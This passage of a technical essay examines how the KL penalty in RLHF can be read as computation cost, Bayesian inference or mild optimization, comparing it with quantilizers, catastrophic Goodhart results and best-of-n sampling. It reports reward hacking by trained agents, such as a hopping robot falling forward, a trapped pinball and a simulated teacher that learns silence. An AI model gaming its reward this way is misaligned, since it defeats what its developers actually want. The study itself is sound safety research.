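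They also point to a regularity that their view doesn't yet explain. Bai and colleagues (2022) found that expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout RLHF training. A short calculation goes some way towards explaining it. If the reward has variance σ² under the reference, a weak tilt raises the expected reward by about σ²/β and costs about σ²/(2β²) nats. Eliminating β gives

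gain ≈ σ · √(2 · KL)

In the three-response example at β = 1, this predicts a gain of 0.41, and the actual gain is 0.46. So a model that moved through a series of tilted references as β gradually fell would show roughly this pattern. Other paths could show it too, so it is still unclear whether trained models reach the posterior.

### Principle or patch

Researchers who discussed the paper online disagreed about whether the penalty has a principled basis. One critic argued that a model should usually end up with no randomness, because it should give whichever output looks best on its estimates. In this critic's view, if users want ten different answers, the reward should include variety, and keeping the model close to web text is a shortcut around that problem. The critic valued the penalty mainly because it keeps the model exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep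 up.

Another participant replied that people may never learn to give good feedback on complex matters, such as whether a model is telling the truth. Staying near the existing data would then be an important safeguard against bad feedback. If developers want a good predictor of text, conditioning it on feedback is exactly the right operation.

A third participant expected that any reasonable method of controlling how far the policy moves would work at the modest amounts of optimization then in use. With suitable tuning, developers could drop the KL term from the reward, because PPO already limits the size of each update. This would weaken the claim that the posterior explains RLHF's success, since such a run has no fixed posterior as its target.

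Much of the dispute depends on whether the goal is a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts, as one reply put it. The reference distribution is useful to a decision-maker only as a starting point, but staying close to it may have value in itself for a conversational system that should draw on human knowledge. Neither position requires the KL term to represent the computation needed to run the model. I find the critic more persuasive about systems that act and the defender more persuasive about systems that predict.

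### Effects on training

Four benefits come up repeatedly in arguments for these terms.

**Exploration.** An agent that settles early on one decent solution never finds the others. Haarnoja and colleagues aim to train policies that learn all the ways of performing a task, and they report better exploration and easier transfer of skills to new tasks in simulations with swimming and walking robots. The entropy bonus also counts the randomness of future actions, so the agent seeks out situations where it will still have several good options.

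The soft maximum is smooth, while an ordinary maximum has a kink wherever the best action changes. With n actions, the soft value exceeds the ordinary maximum by at most β · log n, so the developer can limit the distortion by reducing β.

**Stability.** Suppose two actions have estimated values of 1.00 and 1.01. A small error can reverse their order, and an agent that always takes the action with the higher estimate would then switch completely. At β = 0.1, the soft policy only lowers the second action's probability from 52.5% to 47.5%. Some algorithms instead get stability by penalizing divergence from the policy before the latest update. Because that reference moves with the policy, the penalty limits how fast the policy changes during training but not how far it changes overall, so it can hardly describe a limit on the finished agent.

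**Robustness.** *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) proves that maximizing J is equivalent to playing a game against an imaginary adversary. The agent picks a policy, and the adversary then reduces each output's reward, incurring a penalty that grows exponentially with the reduction. The adversary's best strategy is to reduce rewards most for the outputs whose probability the agent has raised the most.

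In the three-response example at β = 1, the adversary raises A's reward by 0.56 and lowers B's by 0.44 and C's by 1.44. All three responses are then worth 0.56, which is also the score J of the optimal policy. The agent gains nothing by favoring any of them, like a rock-paper-scissors player whose opponent chooses each move at random with equal probability. The result guarantees protection only against this particular adversary, and errors in a real reward model needn't follow its rules.

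### An objection from exploration

O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) also criticize the inference reading. In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, they argue that the posterior in control as inference ignores the agent's uncertainty about the world.

Their simplest example has N actions. Action 1 pays 1. Action 2 pays either 2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability. The rest pay slightly less than 1. A sensible agent tries action 2 once, because a single try reveals which amount it pays. On average, this agent earns 1.5 less than one that knew from the start.

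Soft Q-learning assigns action 2 its average value of 0, so action 2 looks worse than every other action. With 1,000 actions, the agent picks it about once in 2,700 tries at β = 1 and about once in 22 million at β = 0.1. O'Donoghue and colleagues find that the loss grows in proportion to N even at the best setting, where the bonus is so large that the agent chooses almost at random. At other settings, the loss typically grows exponentially.

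They get similar results in a grid world called DeepSea, where the agent reaches the only positive reward by moving right at every step, with a small penalty each time. Soft Q-learning becomes impractical as the grid grows. Thompson sampling, which draws a possible world according to the agent's beliefs and acts optimally for it, still works well. So does K-learning, which keeps the soft maximum but adds a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried. They find the same pattern with small neural networks.

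The objection weakens the claim that entropy gives agents a good way to explore. Random variation helps when useful discoveries lie close to what the agent already does, but helps very little when the agent must seek out specific information. O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that these algorithms often perform very well when exploration isn't the main difficulty, and that they are easy to combine with neural networks.

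The objection also limits what "posterior" can mean. An action's probability under control as inference isn't the agent's degree of belief that the action is best. The objection is less damaging to the Bayesian reading of language-model training, which needs only a well-defined target. But that target depends on the developer's decision about how much reward should count, and it doesn't represent the model's beliefs about which reply is best.

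### Why the choices themselves can't settle it

Every reading so far gives the same best policy. Ortega and Lee remark that, for any policy, one can construct an objective that the policy optimizes. With the KL objective this is easy to do. Pick any β, and assign each output the reward

r(y) = β · log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + a constant

Any observed policy π is then exactly optimal, so an observer who sees only the choices and the reference can fit the formula to any behavior.

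An observer who also knows the rewards can check whether the choices follow the tilted form and estimate β from them. But they can't tell from the estimate whether β = 1 reflects scarce computation, a developer's caution, the stiffness of a rudder or an imaginary adversary. More choices of the same kind would only make the estimate more precise.

Three machines that behave identically illustrate the problem. At each β, they all answer A, B and C with the same probabilities.

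| Machine | Work per answer at β = 1 | Work per answer at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampler | 4.2 responses drawn and scored, on average | 10.3 responses drawn and scored, on average |
| Program that scores every response and applies the formula | 3 responses scored | 3 responses scored |
| Network trained to match the target | 1 response generated | 1 response generated |

Only the sampler does more computation when the penalty is smaller. Evidence about computation can distinguish the machines even when their choices don't. An observer could time them, count the candidates they consider, or halve the time allowed per answer. With half the time, an agent that searches until interrupted should move back towards the reference, while the network should answer as before or fail to answer.

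Defenders of the computational reading can reasonably reply that their agent never calculates J, and that its interrupted search only looks to an observer as if it were optimizing J. Gottwald and Braun make the same distinction between models of what an agent does while reasoning and "as if" models that only describe its behavior. The computation required by the soft backup is then no objection, because the backup is how the theorist computes the policy, and the agent need not compute it that way. A defender could also say that the trained network did its searching during training, and that the computation should be counted there.

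The reply answers the objection that the soft backup refutes the theory. But an "as if" model implies nothing about computation until someone connects β to a measurable resource. For the sampler, that resource is the number of draws. Training computation is a poor substitute, because a developer can set β to 1 or to 0.1 and run the same number of training steps on the same hardware.

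## The view that the KL penalty is a form of mild optimization

In the remaining interpretation, the KL penalty guards against a mistaken reward. AI safety researchers call this mild optimization. Their best-known design for it, the quantilizer, has a proven limit on the harm a mistaken goal can cause, so it is a good standard for judging the KL penalty.

### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduced the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of an AI system told to win money on the stock market. A system that only maximizes its winnings has no reason to avoid a strategy that also crashes the market. A quantilizer starts instead from a trusted distribution over actions, such as the actions a human would be likely to take. It ranks these actions by expected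 utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it copies the trusted distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches the best action in the distribution.

In the three-response example, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 samples only from the highest-reward quarter of the probability. C supplies 0.05 and B supplies the remaining 0.20. Dividing by 0.25 gives C 20% and B 80%, so the agent never answers A. Its expected reward is 1.2.

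The guarantee follows from one fact, which is that a quantilizer never raises an output's probability by more than a factor of 1/q. Outputs wholly inside the top fraction go up by exactly 1/q, and outputs below it drop to zero. An output on the boundary, like B, gets only the probability left over, so it goes up by less. Now let c(y) be a cost that the reward leaves out, which can be zero or positive but never negative. Writing Q for the quantilizer,

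E_Q[c] = Σ Q(y) · c(y) ≤ Σ [π_ref(y)/q] · c(y) = (1/q) · E_ref[c]

So a 0.1-quantilizer's average hidden cost is at most ten times that of the trusted distribution. If one in a million of a human trader's plans would crash the market, a 0.01-quantilizer picks such a plan with a probability of at most one in ten thousand. This bound holds even if the developer doesn't know what c is, or that market crashes are the problem.

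Taylor also proved that no other strategy does better on these terms. Suppose an adversary can assign the hidden cost to any output, as long as the average cost under the trusted distribution stays at k. The adversary does the most damage by putting all the cost on the output whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor, which makes the agent's expected cost k times its highest density ratio. To limit this loss, the agent must limit that ratio. It then earns the most reward by raising the probability of the best outputs as far as the limit allows and never choosing the rest, which is what a quantilizer does.

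Quantilizers also partly answer the objection that an agent aiming only for a good enough result might build a maximizer to get it. MIRI points out that a quantilizer is unlikely to do so if building a maximizer is very improbable under its trusted distribution.

### Where the guarantee runs out

The proof assumes that the hidden part of the reward is a cost. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined what happens without this assumption. If the hidden part can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad, only copying the demonstrations has any guarantee. If it can be arbitrarily good but the possible harm is bounded, the best guarantee comes from either copying or plain maximizing, never from anything in between.

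Carey also ran three small experiments in which the agent saw a flawed reward. In one, a car between two hills earned reward for moving right, and an ordinary reinforcement learner parked on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish line. In another, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, so it leaned forward and fell over. In the third, a pinball game, the learner trapped the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers outperformed the ordinary learners on the true measure in all three. A 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one to which the guarantee applied.

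The guarantee can weaken when an agent makes repeated decisions. An agent that quantilizes each of ten decisions separately with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of ten actions 10¹⁰ times as likely as the trusted distribution would. If the harm depends on the whole sequence, as it might with ten trades that together corner a market, the guarantee weakens by the same factor. In principle, the agent could quantilize over whole plans instead, but these are much harder to sample and judge.

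### The claim that RLHF quantilizes by accident

A participant in an online discussion of alignment called the KL penalty "a more mathematically-elegant version of quantilization". Developers start with the pretrained model's distribution, which they know to be reasonably safe, and optimize it only to a limited extent. According to this participant, developers adopted the penalty because the text became incoherent without it, so the field was "effectively doing quantilization entirely by accident".

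Ziegler and colleagues did want the KL penalty to keep text coherent, but they also wanted it to keep the policy near outputs on which the reward model was valid, which is a mild-optimization motive. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) goes further and describes limiting the damage from reward errors as the penalty's main purpose.

The mathematical half of the claim is more doubtful. A commenter under *Explained simply quantilizers* argued that the important part of Taylor's work was the theorem that quantilizing is the best response to an unknown cost, not the idea of staying close to a safe policy, which RLHF already does. The commenter added that exact optimization under a KL constraint is also optimal, but by a different criterion. The three-response example shows how much the two criteria differ. The last column assumes that C has a hidden cost of 3.

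| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL (nats) | Highest density ratio | Reward after hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.25 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 1.21 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Tilted optimum, β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 4.2 | 0.18 |
| Tilted optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 1.38 | 1.11 | 10.3 | −0.17 |
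| Always C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 20 | −1.00 |

The tilted optimum at β = 0.5 gets more reward than the quantilizer with slightly less divergence, so it is the better policy if divergence measures the risk. But it makes C 10.3 times as likely as the reference does, while the quantilizer makes C only 4 times as likely. If C is the flawed response, this tilted optimum does worse than the untrained model. The tilted optimum at β = 1 has almost the same highest density ratio as the quantilizer but gets a third less reward.

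The quantilizer's advantage here depends on where the flaw is. If the hidden cost is 0.6 on B instead, the reference's average cost is still 0.15, but the quantilizer nets 0.72 and the tilted optimum at β = 0.5 nets 1.17. The quantilizer does better only in the worst case, when the flaw is where optimization has raised the probability most. It is reasonable to plan for that case, because training finds the flaws that raise the reward.

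The KL penalty does have one safety feature that simpler mixtures of reward and imitation lack. It also rewards randomness, so its optimum spreads probability across the answers. Carey warns against agents that add the reward to a bonus for likely actions and then choose the single action with the highest total. At β = 0.5, the totals would be −0.18 for A, 0.31 for B and 0.50 for C, so such an agent would always answer C, with a density ratio of 20.

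### Bounds on the density ratio

If the reward has a lowest value r_min and a highest value r_max, the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective does satisfy a version of Taylor's guarantee. Its density ratio for any output is exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Since Z is an average of exp(r/β) under the reference, it can't be smaller than exp(r_min/β), and therefore

π\*(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ exp((r_max − r_min)/β)

The right-hand side corresponds to 1/q. When a program scores answers 0 or 1, β = 1 guarantees that the hidden cost is at most about 2.7 times that of the reference, while β = 0.1 raises this limit to about 22,000 times. With a reward range of 10 and β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰⁰, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

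A limit on the KL divergence alone gives far less protection. Suppose the reference produces some disastrous output with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10⁴³, and the developer allows a budget of 10 nats. A policy that gives the disaster probability 0.1 and otherwise behaves like the reference has a divergence of

0.1 · log(0.1/e⁻¹⁰⁰) + 0.9 · log 0.9 ≈ 9.77 − 0.09 ≈ 9.7 nats

So the policy stays within budget and produces the disaster one time in ten. The logarithm of the roughly 10⁴²-fold increase in the disaster's probability is about 98 nats, and the KL divergence weights this by the policy's one-in-ten chance of producing the disaster, so the increase adds only about 9.8 nats. A quantilizer with q = e⁻¹⁰ also has a divergence of at most 10 nats, but it can't raise the disaster's probability above e⁻⁹⁰.

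A KL budget still sets some ceiling. If the reference gives an outcome probability ε and the new policy gives it probability p, then

p ≤ (KL + log 2) / log(1/ε)

In the example this comes to about 0.107. The ceiling falls very slowly as the reference gets safer. To halve it with the same budget, developers would have to reduce ε to its square, from one in a million to one in a trillion.

An optimizer would use its budget this way only if the disastrous output earned enough reward. If every other output earns 0, the tilted reference gives the disaster a probability of one in ten when the disaster's reward is about 98β. With β fixed at 0.1, the reward model would have to give the disaster almost 10 points. If developers instead lower β until the divergence reaches 10 nats, one point is enough. The danger therefore depends on how often the reward model gives very high scores by mistake.

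### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues split the measured reward U into the true utility V and an error X, so that U = V + X. They ask how quickly the chance of an extreme error falls as the size of the error grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at), and light-tailed otherwise. Normal distributions are light-tailed, and stock-market returns are an example of a heavy-tailed distribution.

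Their first theorem shows that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, some policy achieves arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence. One such policy raises the total probability of all outputs with rewards above a high threshold t to c/t, keeping their relative odds the same. Each of those outputs earns more than t, so the average reward rises by about c or more. The divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/Pr(U > t)), which shrinks to zero as t increases because the logarithm grows more slowly than t when the tail is heavy.

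Suppose a reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference policy, and let c = 10 and t = 10,000. The policy raises the chance of a score above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in a thousand. This adds at least 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats. If the chance of exceeding t were e⁻ᵗ instead, raising it to one in a thousand would require about 10 nats. The formula for the optimum also fails in the heavy-tailed case, because Z is infinite for every β and the reward-tilted reference does not exist.

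When the error is heavy-tailed and the true utility is light-tailed, such a policy gets its enormous reward almost entirely from errors, and its small divergence leaves its utility no higher than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The result is the opposite if the error has light tails and is independent of the utility. The factor exp(U/β) equals exp(V/β) times exp(X/β), so under independence, tilting by the measured reward shifts the utility exactly as tilting by the true utility would. Kwa and colleagues prove that if utility has no upper limit, the optimal policy's utility grows without limit as β falls.

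Heavy-tailed reward error is a problem for quantilizers too. Kwa and colleagues also study policies that sample from the reference distribution restricted to outputs above a reward threshold, as a quantilizer does for a given q. If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of utility, the average utility of such a policy returns to the reference's average as the threshold rises. The selection then gains nothing, though the quantilizer's limit on hidden harm still holds.

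To find out which case applies in practice, they tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would wrongly score highly. The best sequence was so improbable under Llama that using it 1% of the time would raise the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average reward by only about 0.02.

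These results suggest that the errors of these two models are light-tailed, but no search can cover the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and a stronger search might find worse ones. The assumption that error is independent of utility is less secure. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which utility, V, is normal with variance 1, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of utility and its tails are light, yet the outputs with the most extreme rewards have an average utility of zero, because only mediocre outputs have errors. Kwa and colleagues think error and utility are probably dependent in real reward models, so they conclude that the KL term can't be the whole explanation for RLHF's success.

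Developers can rule out the heavy-tailed case by clipping the reward to a fixed range. Clipping works when the reward is only a rough proxy, but it is a poor choice for a trading agent, which would stop distinguishing a large loss from a ruinous one.

### A reference that imitates a trusted policy

So far the reference has been the trusted distribution. But a pretrained language model only predicts what people write, and a small divergence from the model doesn't imply a small divergence from the people. Suppose a human teacher never threatens a student, while a model of the teacher does so once in a thousand lessons. The teacher's divergence from the model is 0.001 nats, but the divergence from the teacher is infinite for the model and for any policy that copies it.

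*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that more data needn't close this gap. Its theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable theory of the demonstrator's behavior and halves a theory's initial weight for each extra bit in its program. For any theory in which the demonstrator always behaves well, there is another in which the demonstrator behaves the same way until some event first happens and pursues maximum reward from then on. The second theory's program is Δ bits longer because it must also describe the event, the reward and the search for a good policy.

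Until the event happens, the two theories make identical predictions, so no data can favor one over the other, and the imitator must keep giving the second theory at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. When the event does happen, a reinforcement learner can switch to the reward-seeking behavior with a KL divergence of at most about 0.69 · Δ nats, and continuing that behavior adds almost no more, however long it lasts. If Δ is 50 bits, the switch takes 35 nats. Even with a limit of 10 nats, the learner could switch about 30% of the time. More training data helps only by using up the simple events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly.

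Cohen and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated teacher, which earned reward for how positive a student's replies sounded. The language model Mixtral-8x7B served as the teacher's reference and also played the student. They built the limit on divergence into the policy's architecture because they couldn't find a fixed penalty that worked. When the penalty was small, the teacher ignored it after finding a high-reward strategy, and when it was large, the teacher didn't learn anything.

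With a KL budget of 20 nats for a whole conversation of 256 tokens, the agent, playing a teacher, learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5. Once a conversation has gone silent, further silence is easy to predict, so it adds little KL divergence. With 10 nats, the agent did this only part of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, preferred the original model's conversations to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

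Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher who stays silent throughout, so the agent had probably moved further from real teachers than from the model of them. When conversations were longer but the total KL budget was the same, silence was about as common as in shorter ones with 10 nats and more common with 20. They therefore advise developers to track the divergence of a whole output, because the divergence per token can be tiny even when one change in behavior adds a lot to the total.

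The experiment supports the claim that a learner can steer a predictor into simple behavior that people rarely show, with little KL divergence. It doesn't test the theorem's other main premise, that reward-seeking behavior is simple to describe, and a language model only loosely resembles the theorem's idealized imitator. The theorem is also a stronger argument against limits on KL divergence than against limits on the density ratio. With the same imitator, a 0.01-quantilizer over whole conversations could make a one-in-2⁵⁰ behavior at most 100 times as likely.

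Cohen and colleagues recommend changing the reference rather than replacing the KL divergence with total variation distance, which adds up the differences in probability. Under a total variation limit, only the actions with the highest measured reward become more likely, even when the reference is perfectly trustworthy. Their preferred imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible theory gives it, and uses the remaining probability to ask a human for help. With high probability, its estimates never exceed the demonstrator's true probabilities, so staying close to the imitator guarantees staying at least as close to the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows how to compute a practical version of it.

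### When the reference moves

Developers often train a model in stages, and Lambert notes that they sometimes use an earlier checkpoint as the reference. The participant who called RLHF accidental quantilization saw this as the way to lose the benefits of quantilization, because a model can move far from the original by "repeatedly diverging a little bit".

If each stage reaches its exact optimum, the first stage multiplies the reference by exp(r/β). A second stage that uses the result as its reference multiplies by exp(r/β) again. After k stages, the policy is the same as one produced by a single stage with a penalty of β/k. If the reward changes between stages, the exponents still add.

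In the three-response example with β = 1, four stages move the probability of C from 0.05 to 0.21, 0.52, 0.78 and 0.91. The stages diverge from their own references by 0.25, 0.28, 0.16 and 0.07 nats. These add up to 0.76, but the final policy is 2.54 nats from the original. A developer who watched only the divergence at each stage would see it shrink after the second stage while the model came closer to always choosing C.

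Quantilizers have the same weakness. Taking the top tenth of the top tenth gives the top hundredth, so k stages weaken the guarantee from 1/q to 1/qᵏ. But because density ratios multiply, a developer who knows q and k can still state the overall limit, while there is no such rule for KL divergences. In both cases, the remedy is to keep measuring against the original reference.

### Restraint without scarcity

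None of these proofs depends on how the agent arrived at its probabilities. The 1/q guarantee holds whether a quantilizer samples a few plans or evaluates every one. MIRI presented the design as a way to make very powerful AI systems safer, and computation is least likely to limit those systems. The safeguard matters less for an agent too weak to work out how to crash the market.

Mild optimization doesn't necessarily take less computation either. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to decisions over many steps by adding a penalty to the reward. It also gives an efficient algorithm for the resulting policy and concludes that quantilization is "not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimization".

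One critic of quantilizers described them as, for practical purposes, perfect optimizers that must specify their strategy in at most log₂(1/q) bits. This limit is close to Ortega and Braun's measure of the resources needed to narrow a choice, which is log 4, or two bits, for narrowing to the top quarter. But the limit restricts how selective the agent can be without restricting how long it takes to choose.

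The two readings also have different implications for moving the reference. Ortega's small fine-tuning steps move it, which reduces search. In the example, a rejection sampler that reaches the optimum for β = 0.5 by way of the one for β = 1 needs 4.2 draws per answer for the first step and 2.4 for the second, compared with 10.3 in a single step. This makes sense if the penalty represents the computation search requires, but if the penalty is there to protect against a mistaken reward, moving the reference removes that protection.

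## Whether greater divergence costs the agent more computation

If the KL divergence represents the computation that goes into a decision, an agent that moves further from its reference should need more computation. The other two interpretations don't imply this. The prediction holds fairly well for agents that search anew each time they act, but poorly for agents that learned their behavior beforehand.

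### Search at run time

Best-of-n sampling is one of the simplest searches people run on language models. The model writes n candidate replies, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. In the three-response example, best-of-4 returns A only when all four draws are A, which happens 0.7⁴ = 24% of the time. It returns C when at least one draw is C, which happens 19% of the time, and B in the remaining 57%. Best-of-4 raises the expected reward from 0.35 to 0.95, diverges from the reference by 0.46 nats, and takes four draws per answer.

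Best-of-n can return an output only if that output turns up among the n draws, and the chance of this is at most n times its chance in a single draw:

π_n(y) ≤ n · π_ref(y)

So no density ratio exceeds n, and the KL divergence, which averages the logarithms of these ratios, can't exceed log n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove a tighter limit, assuming that no two outputs have the same reward. Line up the possible outputs from worst to best along an interval of length 1, and give each a stretch as long as its reference probability. Drawing from the reference is then the same as picking a random point on the interval, and best-of-n keeps the rightmost of n points. That point lies below v only if all n points do, which has probability vⁿ, so its probability density at v is n·vⁿ⁻¹. A single random point has density 1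 everywhere. The divergence between the two is

∫₀¹ n·vⁿ⁻¹ · log(n·vⁿ⁻¹) dv = log n − (n−1)/n

The user sees only which stretch the point landed in, and throwing away its exact position can only reduce the divergence. Therefore

KL(π_n‖π_ref) ≤ log n − (n−1)/n

| Draws per answer | Expected reward | KL (nats) | Upper bound on KL | Highest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
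| 2 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 1.56 | 1.58 | 1.84 | 11.2 |
| 64 | 1.96 | 2.78 | 3.17 | 19.2 |
| 256 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.55 | 20 |

At first the divergence rises with the number of draws, as the cost interpretation predicts. But it can't exceed 3.00 nats, the divergence of a policy that always answers C. The last 192 draws add 0.22 nats, and further draws add computation but no divergence.

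Many researchers had treated the bound as the exact divergence. Beirami and colleagues refute this with a model that has two equally likely outputs. Its best-of-n divergence never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats), but the bound is 5.9 nats for a thousand draws. They also tested Google's Gemma 9B model on a few prompts chosen to illustrate the problem. For prompts with one obvious reply, such as a question about the capital of France, the bound was already well above the true divergence at around 20 draws.

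When the best output is rare, the divergence plateaus as the number of draws increases. In another example from the paper, the best of five outputs has a probability of one in ten thousand, and the other four share the rest equally. Twenty draws give a divergence of 1.37 nats, and a hundred give 1.41. The divergence starts to climb towards its maximum of 9.2 nats only with thousands of draws.

### A floor on the cost of blind search

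The counting argument also covers searches that don't fix the number of draws in advance. As with the rejection sampler, any procedure that draws whole outputs from the reference and returns one of them needs at least as many draws on average, E[N], as its highest density ratio. So KL ≤ log E[N], and a divergence of d nats takes at least eᵈ draws on average. This is the soundest version of the view that KL measures computation. But it gives only a lower bound, and searches that use about the same amount of computation can exceed that bound by very different amounts.

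| Search | Average draws | Expected reward | KL (nats) | Fewest draws this KL allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampler for β = 1 | 4.2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 1.3 |
| Best-of-4 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 1.6 |
| First output with a reward of at least 1 | 3.3 | 1.17 | 1.20 | 3.3 |

The bottom row describes the search of Simon's house seller, who takes the first acceptable offer. Beirami and colleagues call it rewind-and-repeat. Its divergence is exactly the logarithm of its average number of draws, as in Ortega and Braun's derivation, so it reaches the lower bound. Beirami and colleagues also show how to estimate the divergence from the number of draws. If the search succeeds on draw M, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1), which is correct on average. For an agent that searches this way, KL measures the amount of search on a logarithmic scale.

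Beirami and colleagues find that best-of-n gets more reward for a given divergence, while rewind-and-repeat gets more reward for a given amount of computation. Divergence therefore does not measure computation in this comparison, and they leave open how best to trade off computation, reward and divergence.

The agreement improves for long outputs. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) compares best-of-n with the best policy under a KL limit, for outputs whose tokens are independent of each other. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the result to tokens that depend on a fixed number of earlier ones, assuming that the reward is a sum of local contributions. With an allowance of δ nats for each of m tokens, best-of-n with n = exp(mδ) approaches the KL-limited optimum, per token, as m grows. At 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token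 reply therefore takes about e¹⁰, or 22,000, draws.

Computation grows exponentially with divergence here because the search judges only finished replies. Beirami and colleagues note that choosing the best of n candidates after each block of text generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and divergence with an n about ten times smaller than choosing among whole replies. If a reply has ten blocks and the search chooses between two candidates for each, the total divergence can reach 10 × 0.19 = 1.9 nats while the model writes only as much text as two full replies. A search that drew only whole replies would need at least 6.9 draws to reach the same divergence. Searching block by block requires a reward model that can judge an unfinished reply.

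The number of draws that corresponds to a given penalty coefficient β also depends on how the rewards are distributed. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that best-of-n is the optimum of a KL-penalized objective with β = 1/(n−1), provided that the reward is, apart from a small correction, the logarithm of the fraction of reference outputs that a reply matches or beats. Halving β from 1/9 to 1/18 then requires 19 draws instead of 10. For ordinary rewards, *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives an approximation under strong assumptions in which β falls roughly as 1/√(2 log n), so halving β requires about 10,000 draws instead of 10.

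### A trained network that imitates the search

Best-of-4 sampling requires four draws for every use. Amortization instead uses computation during training so that a network can later produce in one pass what would otherwise require a search.

Sessa and colleagues do this for best-of-n. They fine-tune a model to imitate best-of-n outputs and also reward it when its replies rank well against replies from the reference. After training, the model writes one reply per prompt. In the three-response example, a perfectly trained network would give A, B and C with probabilities 0.24, 0.57 and 0.19. It would diverge by 0.46 nats and need one draw. A network trained to imitate best-of-64 would diverge by 2.78 nats and also need one draw. Fine-tuning changes the values of a network's weights but usually not their number, so the arithmetic per token is the same at any divergence.

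Google DeepMind used J-BOND, the practical version of this method, to fine-tune its Gemma 1.1 models. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) also trains a model to mimic the best-of-n distribution, and reports that the model's replies often beat the reference model's while otherwise differing little from them. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) pursues the same goal with a third method. These networks only approximate their targets, which affects what they answer but not how long they take.

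Training a model to imitate best-of-n moves the search into training, where it can be done with fewer draws. Applying best-of-2 to a best-of-2 policy is the same as best-of-4, and ten such rounds amount to best-of-1,024. Imitating best-of-1,024 directly would take 1,024 draws for every training example. Working up to it in rounds, with the latest model as the new reference, takes two draws per example in each round. J-BOND generates three replies per prompt at each step, two from a slowly updated copy of the model and one from the model itself.

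The computation used in training is spread over every later answer. Suppose that training takes as much computation as 30 million draws and replaces best-of-4, saving three draws per answer. The savings match the training computation after 10 million answers, and after a billion answers, training has used 0.03 draws per answer. The computation per answer therefore depends on how many answers the model gives, which has no effect on the KL divergence. Training can also take more computation than it saves if it has to be repeated. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that developers have to retrain a fine-tuned model whenever preferences change, whereas best-of-n needs only a new reward model.

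### Ortega's fine-tuning loop

Ortega's own proposal for language models ends in amortization as well. The procedure in *Stochastic Blahut Arimoto for Fine-Tuning LLMs* repeats four steps:

1. Tilt the current model very slightly towards reward, using a penalty so large that the rejection sampler accepts nearly every draw, and collect N samples.
2. Put each sample through the stricter acceptance test that belongs to the target penalty.
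3. If all N pass, stop.
4. Otherwise, fine-tune the model on the samples and start again with the result as the new reference.

The loop ends when almost any single draw from the model would pass, so search is no longer needed. By then the model differs from the reward-tilted reference. In the three-response example with a target of β = 1, a draw from the exact target passes the test only 41% of the time, so the chance that sixteen draws all pass is less than one in a million. With N = 16, a penalty of 5 for each small step and perfect fine-tuning, the model reaches the target after five rounds. It then typically continues for about twelve more and ends up answering C about 85% of the time, compared with 21% under the target.

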